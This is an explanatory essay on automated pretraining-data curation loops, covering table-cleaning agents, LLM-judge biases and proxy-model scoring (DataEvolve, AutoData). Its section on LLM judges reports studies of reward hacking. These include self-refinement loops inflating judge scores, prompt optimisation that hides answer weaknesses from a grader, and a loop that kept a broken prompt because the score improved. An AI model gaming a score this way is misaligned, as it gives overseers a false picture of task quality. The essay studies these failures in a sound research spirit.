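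TabClean also attaches a *guard* to each repair, a condition that must hold before the repair can run. For example, a program that standardises times might turn "730" into "07:30" but leave any value it can't interpret with confidence. This offers some protection against cases the sample missed. TabClean had a higher F1 than four other cleaning systems on five of six benchmarks, measured on rows outside the sample. However, it had correct answers to learn from, which a loop that cleans web text usually lacks.

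### Fresh documents in every round

DataEvolve draws different documents in each round, which Mi and colleagues say prevents rule sets "from overfitting to specific examples".

Reading new documents each round does help against rules as narrow as the "Key points" one described earlier, since a new batch would soon expose them. It also makes faults easier to find. If the observer reads 100 new documents in each of 30 rounds, a pattern found in 1 of every 1,000 documents has a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

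After an instruction has survived 20 rounds, the judge has checked its effects on up to 1,000 pairs. But the loop can lose much of this evidence, because the designer receives only the best rule set and its analysis. Suppose that rule set contains a harmful instruction, but none of its 50 pairs showed the damage. A revision keeps the instruction, and this time the sample includes a ruined page, so the judge lowers the score. The designer then goes back to the earlier rule set and gets no record of the fault unless the judge added it to the issue list.

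The final choice still depends on small samples, because the loop scores each rule set only once, on 50 pairs. Any instruction that first appeared in the winning round has had no other test. Luck also inflates the winning score. If all 30 rule sets were equally good and ratings had the same assumed standard deviation of 1.5, the winner would score about 0.4 points above its true average. Changing the documents each round doesn't prevent this. The loop could remove most of the luck by rating the top few rule sets again on several hundred new pages, which would take far less compute than training a model.

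### Errors that no single row reveals

Some errors appear only when an agent compares many items, and a larger sample won't reveal them if the agent judges each item on its own. Early table-cleaning agents often didn't have to make such comparisons. Li and colleagues, for instance, left consistency between columns out of AutoDCWorkflow's quality checks because its cleaning operations worked on one column at a time.

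Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2025), in *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets*, tested both kinds of error. They took three popular datasets from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and planted three errors in the training data of each. They also gave two data scientists an hour per dataset to attempt the same task.

| Dataset | Size | Planted errors | Data scientists' improvement |
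|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 408 rows, 12 columns | Half the female survivors relabelled as male; half the married women who died given ages from 2 to 8; fares cut to a tenth for passengers with titles such as "Dr." or "Lady" | 6.2% |
| Meat consumption by country | 9,160 rows, 10 columns | Poultry near zero in eight particular years; very high fish consumption in 11 landlocked countries; totals for six countries inflated by a further 30% each year from 1997 to 2004 | 2.5% |
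| Hotel bookings | 100,000 rows, 28 columns | 10 days added to every booking's lead time in 2016; all 2017 bookings through travel agents and tour operators marked non-refundable; 70% of "Portugal" entries blanked outside 2015 | 0% |

Bendinelli and colleagues ran GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash six times on each dataset, 72 runs in all. Each agent could run Python code and use a tool that trained a fixed model on each table the agent submitted, then returned the model's score on clean test data. The agent couldn't change the training process, add rows or columns, or draw plots. A run ended after 200,000 tokens, and its best submission counted.

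No model fully made up for the planted errors on any dataset. The agents did best on the Titanic data, which the data scientists had also found easiest. On the hotel data, every model improved the score by less than 1%.

The agents usually started with summary statistics and the first few rows, then looked for impossible values such as negative numbers. They could catch a value that was odd in itself or didn't fit the rest of its row. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, flagged surprisingly high fish consumption in landlocked countries such as Afghanistan and Nepal, but it then multiplied the high values by 0.3, an arbitrary figure. Agents similarly filled the blanked countries in the hotel data with "Other", although the undamaged 2015 records showed that Portugal was the most common country. Only one run, by GPT-4o, handled this error properly.

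None of the models found the 10 days added to lead times in 2016. A booking made 40 days ahead looks as normal as one made 30 days ahead, so an agent could read thousands of altered rows without seeing anything wrong. It would have to compare 2016 with other years, then decide whether guests had really started booking earlier. The agents had all 100,000 rows, so sample size was not the obstacle. DataEvolve's judge could miss a similar change in text. It rates each cleaned page against the original, so a slight shift in the same direction on every page could look harmless each time.

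About 85% of o3-mini's Python calls went into preparing a new version of the table to submit, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, and between 8% and 14% of each model's submissions were invalid. When Bendinelli and colleagues gave Gemini ten times as many tokens, its improvement rose from 3.7% to 8.9% on the Titanic data and from 0.1% to 1.9% on the hotel data, but only from 1.5% to 1.8% on meat consumption. Some of this increase may come from more attempts at the same test set. Hints about where the errors were usually helped, although a vague hint sometimes led an agent to attempt a column repair that lowered the score.

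The experiment used only three datasets, and the researchers chose the errors, so it can't show how often agents miss such shifts in general. The hotel errors were hard for people too, since the data scientists made no progress on them.

### Evidence from newer models

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025. Studies from 2026 have tested related abilities, with mixed results.

The closest study is *Exploring Agentic Approaches for Data Issue Detection and Repair in AI-Assisted Visualization*, by Kashireddy, Fariha and Jasim (2026). They planted five errors in a table of 100 emergency calls and tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two older models. Working alone, all four models detected a missing value in a column where every other entry was 1, but none repaired it correctly. GPT-5 found and fixed a conflict between two records of the same call's time without being told where to look.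 It was also the only model to detect that the same coordinates appeared with different places, but it couldn't repair the error. Dividing the work among five specialised agents didn't reliably help. In one such run, Claude dropped a whole row because of a corrupted postcode, though a reviewing agent caught the change. The study was small and exploratory, used only one table, and describes what the models did without reporting success rates.

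A model can also miss an error in the sample it reads. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables*, changed only the order of the rows in tables adapted from *RADAR* (2025), a benchmark of tables with planted errors. When GPT-5 Mini read the tables directly, it found all the relevant faulty rows 43.9% of the time if they were near the top and 60.6% if they were near the bottom. Spreading the faulty rows further apart lowered the success rates of all three models tested by 8 to 16 percentage points. DataEvolve's observer, which reads 100 documents at a time, may also miss errors because of where they appear in the batch.

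Finding the errors was only part of the difficulty. When Zhang and colleagues marked the faulty values, the models answered questions about the tables little or no better. When the models could run code, their accuracy was 39 to 59 points higher with the values already repaired than with the values only marked.

Tests on familiar data can make a data-cleaning model look better than it is. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected 91% of the faulty release years in a table of real films. When they replaced the names with invented ones, it corrected only 18%, although the table still contained the same candidate years. In another test, they gave well-known films different directors and told the models to rely on the table. Commercial models still changed as many as 40% of these entries towards the real director. A model that does this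 could damage accurate text that contradicts a familiar fact.

None of these three studies planted a uniform shift like the one in the hotel data. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions (2026)* comes closer. It found that models across several families commonly failed when a table's contents had shifted vertically, an error that can be recognized only by looking at the whole table. GPT-5's partial success suggests that newer models are better at comparing fields. Any of these models could probably calculate average lead times by year if asked, but an agent looking for unknown errors has to think of that comparison on its own.

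## Scoring by a language-model judge

Rating more documents makes a judge's average score more precise, but it doesn't make that score a better guide to what a model will learn from the data. A judge that gives higher scores to polished prose will do so whether it rates 50 pages or 50,000. Over 30 rounds, the rules can shift steadily towards selecting such prose.

### How ratings and comments steer the rules

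In reinforcement learning, a scorer gives each of a model's outputs a number called a reward, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. DataEvolve trains no model during its rounds, but the judge's rating works much like a reward because it determines which rule set the designer revises next and which one finally cleans the whole category. The designer adapts a page of English instructions to the score, instead of a set of parameters.

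The judge also influences the rules more directly, through its comments. Mi and colleagues prompt it for suggestions ranked by impact, with "exact instruction to add" as an example of how specific they should be. If the rule set has the best score so far, the designer receives these suggestions in its next prompt.

Suppose the judge comments that some medical pages still name the hospital department that wrote them, and suggests an instruction to delete such lines. The designer adds the instruction, the cleaner follows it, and the same judge rates the result. The score will probably rise, whether or not the change would improve a model trained on the pages.

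The designer could learn from the comment which change would raise the score, whereas a bare number would have shown only that one attempt beat another. Even without comments, rewriting a prompt can be a fast way to fit a score. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026), reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt rewriting on the same tasks before its scores levelled off.

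### Rising scores, falling quality

*Reward hacking* occurs when a system raises its score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large scoring model in place of human judgement and trained smaller models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The answers' scores from the smaller models kept rising, while their scores from the large model rose at first and then fell.

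One of their methods was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The true score (the stand-in's) followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual output. The number α reflects how quickly true quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat into the gain. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and any further optimisation lowers it. Larger imitations, which copied the stand-in more faithfully, allowed higher true scores.

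DataEvolve's final choice of one rule set from 30 resembles best-of-n. By the formula that Gao and colleagues use, picking the best of 30 independent answers gives d ≈ 1.6, and picking the best of 60,000, the most they tried, gives d ≈ 3.2. DataEvolve's search could go much further than 30 independent tries would, because each revision builds on the best earlier rule set with the judge's advice. Nobody has measured α and β for cleaning rules, so the location of the peak is unknown.

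Gao and colleagues also explain why random error is less dangerous than consistent error. If the proxy equals true quality plus well-behaved random noise, selection partly favors the noise, but true quality still rises on average. Quality usually falls only when the proxy's errors depend on what the output is like. A judge's consistent taste pushes DataEvolve's rules in a particular direction, whereas the luck of drawing 50 easy pages is mostly random noise and just makes the process less efficient.

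A judge's scores can also rise faster than quality when no model is being trained. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had one language model act as both author and judge of college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 and commented on it, the author revised it, and the cycle ran five times. Human graders used the same scoring guide to rate every version without knowing its history. With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores for them were still rising at the end.

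The judge's scores clearly differed from the human graders' scores when the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but the gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. A copy of the judge that read each essay without the conversation also gave scores close to the human graders'.

DataEvolve has some of this protection because its judge and designer are different models, and the judge's prompt doesn't contain earlier rule sets or ratings. However, both models read the same issue list, so if the observer records a harmless feature as a fault, the designer will write a rule against it and the judge will check whether it was removed.

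Pan and colleagues also scored the essays on four qualities. With GPT-3.5, human and judge scores kept rising together only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human scores levelled off or fell. If the same holds for data cleaning, a judge's rating may be a fair guide to whether stray page tags have been removed, but a poor guide to whether the page is still as instructive.

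Biddulph and Carroll's study comes closer to DataEvolve's designer, because a model repeatedly rewrote another model's instructions to raise a score. The judge was GPT-5-mini, as in DataEvolve. In one task, a model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then criticise its own answer. The judge also read the criticism, so the model could score higher by hiding its answer's weaknesses. Across the three tasks, optimisation generally raised the flawed score and lowered true quality. This is evidence that instructions can adapt to a judge's blind spots. It isn't evidence that they usually will, because Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks with exploitable scoring and, in these runs, told the rewriting model to look for exploits.

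The optimised instructions often described the trick in plain English, and deleting those passages raised true quality again. This is encouraging for curation loops, whose rule sets are short enough for a person to read. But a harmful rule to normalise punctuation or delete unclear sentences is harder to recognise than an instruction to flatter a grader, because it looks like ordinary good practice. To see the problem, a reader would have to know which useful pages the rule damages.

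Reports from production loops are rarer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes several months of running loops that rewrote prompts for contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. One prototype loop, which was supposed to bring a judge's ratings of code closer to those of experts, replaced the judge's whole scoring guide with placeholder text. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. This default happened to be closer to the expert average, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop kept the broken prompt.

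*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also by Wahi (2026), describes a subtler case. After a revised prompt adopted the vocabulary that the judge preferred in explanations, the share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi's test sets had only 9 to 100 cases each, and these are individual incidents, so they don't show how often such failures occur.

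### Biases that could change the rules

In a loop that only compares scores, a judge's bias matters when it favours something that a rule set can change, such as length, completeness or the amount of rewriting. Adding one point to every rating does no harm, because the same rule set still scores highest.

Judges can also be generous less uniformly, by accepting bad work almost as readily as good work. *Beyond Consensus (2025)* had 14 language models check feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most accepted over 96% of the correct feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. Damage in a cleaned page may be easier to spot, because the judge can compare the page with the original. But if the judge caught only a quarter of damaged pages, finding no damage in 50 pairs would rule out only damage rates above 23%. With a judge that caught every damaged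 page, the same result would rule out rates above 5.8%.

The bias toward completeness, a preference for text that feels finished, has the most direct evidence from pretraining text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), models not trained as judges were asked to choose the better of two continuations of a passage, one of which a model had deliberately made worse. Llama 3.3 70B chose correctly 66% to 85% of the time, depending on the type of text, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did little better than guessing. The main fault was a preference for continuations that felt finished over ones that fitted the passage, which further training reduced.

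A judge with that preference would reward a cleaner for deleting a half-finished final sentence, even one with a useful fact in it. Mi and colleagues print two rule sets, and both remove incomplete material. But a careful human editor might write the same rule, so its presence doesn't prove that the judge's preference produced it.

Judges also tend to favour longer answers, although *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found no length bias in one of them. It warns that a judge's overall agreement with people can hide such biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also describes a preference for specific details such as numbers and technical terms. In a cleaning loop, both biases could be useful, because they would lower the scores of rules that delete too much. They could also lead a judge to score a dense, technical page above an equally good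 plain one.

A judge's preference for related models could be more troublesome. All four of DataEvolve's models come from OpenAI, so the judge rates text edited by a model from its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews several studies of this preference, including one that still found it after adjusting for the quality of the answers. Without that adjustment, a judge might give related models higher scores only because their answers are better. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) discusses one possible cause of the preference, which is that judges give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them.

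Any bonus the judge gives the cleaner's prose would grow with the amount of that prose on the page, so a rule set that let the cleaner rephrase whole sentences would gain more than one that only deleted page tags. A fixed bonus would cancel out, because the same cleaner applies every rule set. The judge is supposed to check that the meaning survives, which limits this effect but wouldn't stop harmless-looking paraphrase. No one has tested DataEvolve's judge for this bias, and swapping in a judge from another company would be an easy first test.

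The layout of the judge's prompt may also affect the scores, since it always labels the first text in each pair "Original Text" and the second "Cleaned Text". *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that labels identifying whose text a judge is reading can bias it in either direction. The label "Cleaned" could similarly suggest that the second text should be better. Any such bias should affect all rule sets about equally, so it would distort their scores more than their ranking.

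DataEvolve's template also puts all the pairs it receives in one prompt. If the template gets all 50, and pages average 1,000 tokens before cleaning and 750 after, the judge has to read about 87,500 tokens and write 50 ratings. According to *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), judging several items in one call generally makes the judgements worse and less useful for training.

### What DataEvolve's judge is told to reward

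Mi and colleagues publish no individual ratings, so the effects of the judge's prompt described below are inferences from its wording.

The judge has to consider whether the cleaned text is "noticeably better than the original", which can count against pages that were already good. The scoring guide adds to the problem by reserving 9 and 10 for "significant quality improvement" and placing "minimal or no improvement" in the 3–4 band, alongside many unresolved issues. A clean page that the cleaner correctly left alone has no unresolved issues but also no improvement, so it fits none of the bands. A lenient judge might give it a 9, but a judge that followed the wording closely could hardly give it more than a middling score.

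This can reward unnecessary editing. Suppose one page in five needs no cleaning. Rule set A leaves those pages alone and gets a 5 for each, while rule set B makes cosmetic changes and gets an 8. If both score 8 on all the other pages, A averages 7.4 and B averages 8.0. The 0.6 difference is about three times the sampling error of 0.2 estimated earlier for an average of 50 ratings, so the loop would usually keep B. The problem should be worst in the high-quality categories, where more pages need no work.

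One of the before-and-after examples in Mi and colleagues' appendix, the travel-health warning about African lakes, contains an edit of this kind. The cleaner correctly removed the publisher's legal notice, but it also reworded the preceding sentence, which advised readers to avoid infection by not bathing or walking barefoot in fresh water. The new sentence keeps the advice but omits the reason. The original sentence needed no repair, and the printed rule set contains no instruction to paraphrase. A judge comparing the two versions could still see a neater page with its main message intact.

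The judge also has to look for unnecessary deletions, but only large ones. If the cleaner removes one short explanatory phrase from each page, no pair contains a large deletion, even though the corpus loses millions of these phrases.

The criteria also don't include whether the text is true. The observer's prompt lists accuracy as a feature of good training data, but the judge's prompt covers only misleading elements that cleaning introduces. For example, the original text in the appendix's mathematics sample is a forum page headed "2 Answers", where two people try to find the maximum of the same function. One gives the correct location, 1/√(2n+1). The other leaves out a factor of 2 when differentiating and gets 1/√(n+1).

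The cleaner tidied the grammar of both answers, kept the wrong formula and deleted the "2 Answers" heading, so the page now reads like a single solution that contradicts itself. It kept the formula because its instructions forbid changes to the mathematics, a sensible rule for a model that might "correct" things wrongly. The judge is still unlikely to mark the page down, because the error was there before, the punctuation is better, and the heading looks like page clutter.

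The prompt's sample output may also influence the scores. All its example ratings are either 7 or 8.5. If the judge treats these as typical, its ratings will cluster in that range, and the loop will have to choose between rule sets on differences smaller than the sampling error. The sample also puts each score before its comment, so the judge can't use the comment to work out the score. GPT-5-mini can reason before it writes its answer, which may make the order less important.

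### A standard that changes between rounds

The loop compares a rule set's score with scores from earlier rounds. That comparison is fair only if an 8 in round 3 means the same as an 8 in round 25, which the judge's prompt makes doubtful.

The judge reads the issue list before it rates anything, and the list only grows. It might contain 15 problems in round 3 and 60 in round 25. Completeness is one of the three criteria, so a page with a trivial leftover could count as fully cleaned in round 3 but only partly cleaned in round 25, once the list includes that kind of leftover. The judge also reads the rule set, which shows what the cleaner was trying to do. A modest rule set that achieves all its aims could look more complete than an ambitious one that achieves most of them. The prompt's heading also includes the round number, which might bias the judge in favor of later rounds.

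In the notation used earlier, the rating r(d, f(d, sₜ)) leaves out some of what the judge sees. A fuller version is

r(d, f(d, sₜ); sₜ, Lₜ, t),

where Lₜ is the issue list in round t. Two scores from different rounds can therefore differ even if the original and cleaned pages are exactly the same.

The error could go in either direction. If the longer issue list makes the judge stricter, early rule sets keep an unfair advantage. A rule set from round 5 with a score of 8.4 could stay on top for the rest of the run, while better ones from later rounds score 8.3 against a harder standard. The designer would then keep revising an old rule set, and the loop would appear to have converged. If a high round number makes the judge more lenient, the loop will replace good rule sets with later ones that are no better. Mi and colleagues don't publish the scores by round, which would help show whether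 either happened. A more direct test would be to rate an early and a late rule set again on the same pages, with the same issue list and no round number.

People's standards shift in a similar way. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professional developers grade a language model's output with a tool called EvalGen. The default task was to extract names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

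Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*, and they don't regard it as simply a mistake, because people often need to see output before they can say what they want from it. The same defence applies to DataEvolve's issue list. A list based on 2,500 pages should describe the category's faults better than one based on 100, so a judge that uses it may be applying a better standard.

Some of the developers revised their earlier grades when their criteria changed, but DataEvolve never rescores a rule set. Its archive can therefore mix scores from 30 versions of the standard, and the final selection compares them as if they were equivalent.

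### How well ratings predict training results

Mi and colleagues' main argument for using a judge is that the loop could not run if it had to train a model for every rule set.

Mi and colleagues' evidence that ratings are a good substitute is the comparison described earlier, in which the higher-scoring rule sets produced the better model. But a judge that assigned scores at random would have put two versions in the right order half the time. Training models on two more versions, with all four scores well spaced, would have been a stronger test, because a random judge would have ranked all four correctly only one time in 24. Each extra training run would have been expensive, though.

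This comparison also didn't test whether the judge can choose between a rule set and a slight revision of it, which the loop requires in every round. A judge that can easily tell thorough cleaning from poor cleaning may still be unable to tell round 22 from round 23.

Studies of other data give reasons for caution. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, tested a commercial system that turns recorded conference talks into question-and-answer pairs. The system has two optional stages. In the first, a language model corrects the transcript before the pairs are written, and the second filters and rewords the finished pairs. Shin and Kim switched each stage on and off to produce four corpora from the same 40 Korean sessions on medicine and finance. Four language-model judges and six human experts rated samples on a scale of 1 to 5. Shin and Kim then measured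 how accurately six small models answered 115 questions when given the most relevant pairs from each corpus.

| Stages switched on | Judges' rating | Experts' rating | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Transcript correction | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Filtering | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

Language-model judges and human experts both preferred the corpus that had gone through both stages, but models answered no better with it than with the untouched corpus. Transcript correction raised the ratings and lowered accuracy by 0.061, the only effect of either stage that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The corpora were useful, since the models scored only 0.231 without one. Replacing the judges with people would not have solved the problem, because the experts made the same choice.

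In this study the models looked up the text while answering instead of training on it. Shin and Kim argue that this is a generous test, because a corpus that doesn't help a model that can read it is unlikely to help one that has to learn from it. Their argument is persuasive for facts but less so for pretraining in general, where removing clutter can help in other ways, such as by leaving room for more documents within the same training budget.

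*DataPrep-Bench*, by Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), fine-tuned models on many candidate datasets in six domains and calculated how closely various quality scores tracked the training results. The existing scores worked only in narrow areas or were inconsistent, so that a higher score could accompany better results for one combination of domain and model and worse results for another. The most reliable measure was a new one from the same team, which compares the overall mix of a dataset with a sample of text from the target domain rather than judging quality. Its correlation with training results exceeded 0.70 in mathematics, science and medicine, but no measure worked well in finance or law.

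Both studies show that a plausible quality score can fail to predict usefulness, so one successful comparison is weak evidence that such a score can be trusted. They don't show that DataEvolve's ratings are uninformative, because choosing between whole datasets differs from choosing between two cleaned versions of the same pages, and fine-tuning differs from pretraining. DataEvolve's judge also has an advantage over most quality scores, because it sees each page before and after cleaning. Its ratings are probably adequate for rejecting rule sets that leave obvious clutter or ruin pages, and much less dependable for choosing the best of several good ones.

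Mi and colleagues call the approximation a "more fundamental challenge" than the narrow range of their data or the fixed number of rounds, and suggest adding the results of small training runs to the loop. But in their experiments, the ranking of rule sets sometimes reversed during training, so a rule set that ranks higher after a short run could rank lower after a long one.

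## Scoring by training a model on the cleaned data

Some other loops already use the small training runs that Mi and colleagues suggest. The agent proposes a dataset, the software trains a proxy model on it, and the agent receives the model's test result as its score. That score reflects the whole dataset, so small losses on every page might lower it, even if a judge comparing pages in pairs would overlook them.

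Scoring by training a model takes far more compute than using a judge, and the test result comes without a judge's comments. How much more compute it takes depends on whether the agent edits documents or only selects them. Weco's *AutoData* trains its proxy on about 0.42 billion tokens per trial. To supply that many tokens, DataEvolve's cleaner would have to process about 560,000 documents for each rule set instead of 500, assuming that 750 tokens of each document remain after cleaning. Over 240 rounds, it would process about a fifth of the corpus before the loop had finished choosing its rules. AutoData avoids this processing because its agent only selects documents.

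### Searching for a selection program

AutoData starts from ClimbMix, a corpus of 400 billion tokens that NVIDIA had already curated. The agent has to choose 14.4 million of its 553 million documents, or 2.6%, and it does so by writing a program. The loop tries to improve that program:

choose f to maximise J(A(f(D, x, B))).

Here D is the pool of documents, x their recorded features, B the number to select and f the program. A is a fixed training procedure, and J is the trained model's test score.

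The programs work from a *feature bank*, a set of measurements that Weco computed for each document in advance, including its length and the share of its short token sequences that are distinct, which is low for repetitive boilerplate. Classifiers assign each document one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, giving 576 combinations. The bank also records *perplexity*, which measures how hard the text is for another model to predict. For part of the corpus, Gemini 3 Flash counted factual errors, reasoning steps and invalid reasoning steps, but the best programs for the full corpus use only the cheaper features. Such a program can favour long, varied pages about medicine, but it can't check whether a page gives the right dose.

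To score a program, the software draws 880,000 of the selected documents at random and trains a model with 125 million parameters on them. One run takes about ten minutes on an H100, a high-end training chip. Because small runs are noisy, the software trains four copies on the same documents, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). This reduces the noise from those choices, but not the noise from the random draw of documents.

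Weco ran the search with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro, giving each model 200 steps for each of two objectives. At 40 GPU-minutes per program, the 1,200 programs took about 800 GPU-hours, less than Mi and colleagues' estimate for testing a single rule set at full scale.

### Bits per byte and CORE

One objective was *validation bits per byte*, which measures how well the model predicts text it was not trained on. If the model gives each token the probability p, then

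bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ p over all tokens) ÷ (number of bytes of text).

Fewer bits per byte is better. At 0.95, the model's predictions could compress a 1,000-byte page to about 119 bytes. The measure is sensitive because every token contributes to it, including tokens that no benchmark question would test.

The other objective was *CORE*, an average over 22 tests of commonsense reasoning, reading comprehension and world knowledge. It rescales accuracy on each test so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. For example, 40% on a four-option test becomes (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. CORE is closer to what developers want from a model, but the 125-million-parameter proxy scored only about 0.10, so it did little better than guessing.

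The validation text for bits per byte also came from ClimbMix, so a random sample of ClimbMix has the same mix of text as the validation set. This makes random selection an unusually strong baseline. A program that selects better text, but in a different mix, may score worse on this measure.

Weco, for example, retrained the filter from DCLM, the web corpus described earlier, for use on ClimbMix. A 125-million-parameter model trained on the filtered data scored 0.9954 bits per byte, much worse than the 0.9484 from randomly selected data. On CORE the two scored about the same, 0.1043 and 0.1041. *AutoData* interprets the higher bits per byte as worse language modelling, but some of the difference may only mean that the filtered text is less similar to ClimbMix.

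### One of the winning programs

At step 93 of its search, GPT-5.5 wrote the program with the best bits per byte. The program fills a third of the budget with random documents. For the rest, it draws another 28.7 million documents, divides them into groups of three and keeps one from each group.

Each document in a group gets a score:

s = v + p(v + 1)/2 + l + r.

The term v measures variety of wording and p measures how predictable the text is. The terms l and r penalize an unusual length and an unusual number of characters per token. Since v lies between −1 and 1, the multiplier (v + 1)/2 lies between 0 and 1. A page of repeated menu items is very predictable but has little variety, so it gets little credit for being predictable.

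The program then subtracts up to half the average score of the document's topic and format. Without this step, a category full of high-scoring pages, such as encyclopedia articles, could crowd out the others. Finally, the program adds random noise to each score and keeps the highest in each group. The noise has a particular distribution, called Gumbel, which makes document i win with probability

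e^sᵢ ÷ (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + e^s₃).

If the three scores are 1, 0 and −1, the documents' chances of being selected are 67%, 24% and 9%. Better documents are more likely to be selected, but the program still selects many poor ones.

The other winning programs also apply only weak selection. The best one for CORE, also by GPT-5.5, selects half its documents at random, and Gemini's best program for bits per byte selects 85% at random. This is consistent with stronger selection moving the data too far from ClimbMix, at least for the programs scored on ClimbMix text.

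The CORE program raises a document's score if the documents near it in ClimbMix's file order also score well, and it gives this bonus as much spread as the document's own quality score. If the file order carries no information, the bonus is only noise. Otherwise, the program depends on how NVIDIA happened to arrange its files and may not work on another corpus.

### Results with larger models

Weco applied the best program for each objective, unchanged, to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. These are the averages of three training runs at each size:

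| Selection | 125M | 286M | 537M | 897M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bits per byte (lower is better)** | | | | | |
| Random | 0.9484 | 0.8477 | 0.7806 | 0.7346 | 0.7055 |
| Program found with bits per byte | 0.9475 | 0.8473 | 0.7802 | 0.7349 | 0.7065 |
| Program found with CORE | 0.9529 | 0.8474 | 0.7791 | 0.7334 | 0.7064 |
| **CORE (higher is better)** | | | | | |
| Random | 0.1041 | 0.1403 | 0.2053 | 0.2364 | 0.2609 |
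| Program found with bits per byte | 0.1037 | 0.1568 | 0.1959 | 0.2372 | 0.2647 |
| Program found with CORE | 0.1142 | 0.1430 | 0.2009 | 0.2389 | 0.2727 |

*AutoData* reports that its programs achieved the best bits per byte from 125 million to 897 million parameters, with statistically significant improvements over every baseline, but this holds only if a different program can be chosen for each model size. The program found using bits per byte as the search score beat random selection by 0.0009 at 125 million parameters, the size used in the search. It led by 0.0004 at the next two sizes, then trailed by 0.0003 at 897 million and 0.0010 at 1.3 billion.

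The program found with CORE did the opposite for most of the range. Its bits per byte was 0.0045 worse than random selection's at 125 million parameters, but the best of all the methods at 537 million and 897 million. A loop that scored programs by the proxy's bits per byte would have rejected this program.

This *rank reversal* is hard to attribute to chance variation between training runs. The CORE program was 0.0054 worse than the other program at 125 million parameters and 0.0015 better at 897 million, while repeated runs of either program varied by no more than 0.0004 at those sizes. Chance is a better explanation for the differences at 1.3 billion parameters, where both programs trailed random selection by about 0.001 and the random-selection runs had a standard deviation of 0.0011.

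*AutoData* doesn't test why the ranking changed. One possible reason is that a small, briefly trained model benefits most from text that is quick to learn, whereas a larger model soon learns all it can from that text. The best data for the proxy would then be too easy for the model that developers want to train.

The differences are also tiny in practice. The proxy-scale gain of 0.0009 is about 0.1% of the score, while moving from the smallest model to the next size lowered bits per byte by 0.10. Some of the gain during the search may have been luck, since Weco picked the best of hundreds of programs.

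The CORE results are no clearer. The program found with CORE beat random selection at four of the five sizes. Its lead at 1.3 billion parameters was 0.0118, but its three runs at that size had a standard deviation of 0.0128. The program found with bits per byte was 0.0165 ahead of random selection at 286 million parameters and 0.0094 behind at 537 million. Weco lists the lack of statistical significance in its CORE gains as a limitation. The programs may still help, since three runs could easily fail to detect a real gain of one point, but the evidence doesn't show that they do.

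*AutoData* also compares its programs with three methods designed by people, which mostly did worse than random selection. RegMix trains proxies on different mixtures of topics and fits a formula that predicts the best mixture. Weco gave it 128 proxy runs, whereas each agent's search used 800. The other two were filters, one based on the DCLM classifier and one on perplexity, but NVIDIA had already filtered the corpus. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would beat these methods on raw web text, where there is more to remove.

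### When small experiments predict large ones

Two programs are too few to show how often a proxy leads to the wrong choice. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured this using 25 versions of well-known web corpora. The team trained models of 14 sizes on each, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, using about 820,000 GPU-hours in total. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model, judged by the average of ten benchmarks.

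Models with 150 million parameters picked the right corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Each small run used about 2% of the compute of a large one, by the usual estimate that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens. Accuracy rose steadily with more compute. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of extrapolating from several small sizes to the large one, but none did better than ranking the corpora at one small size.

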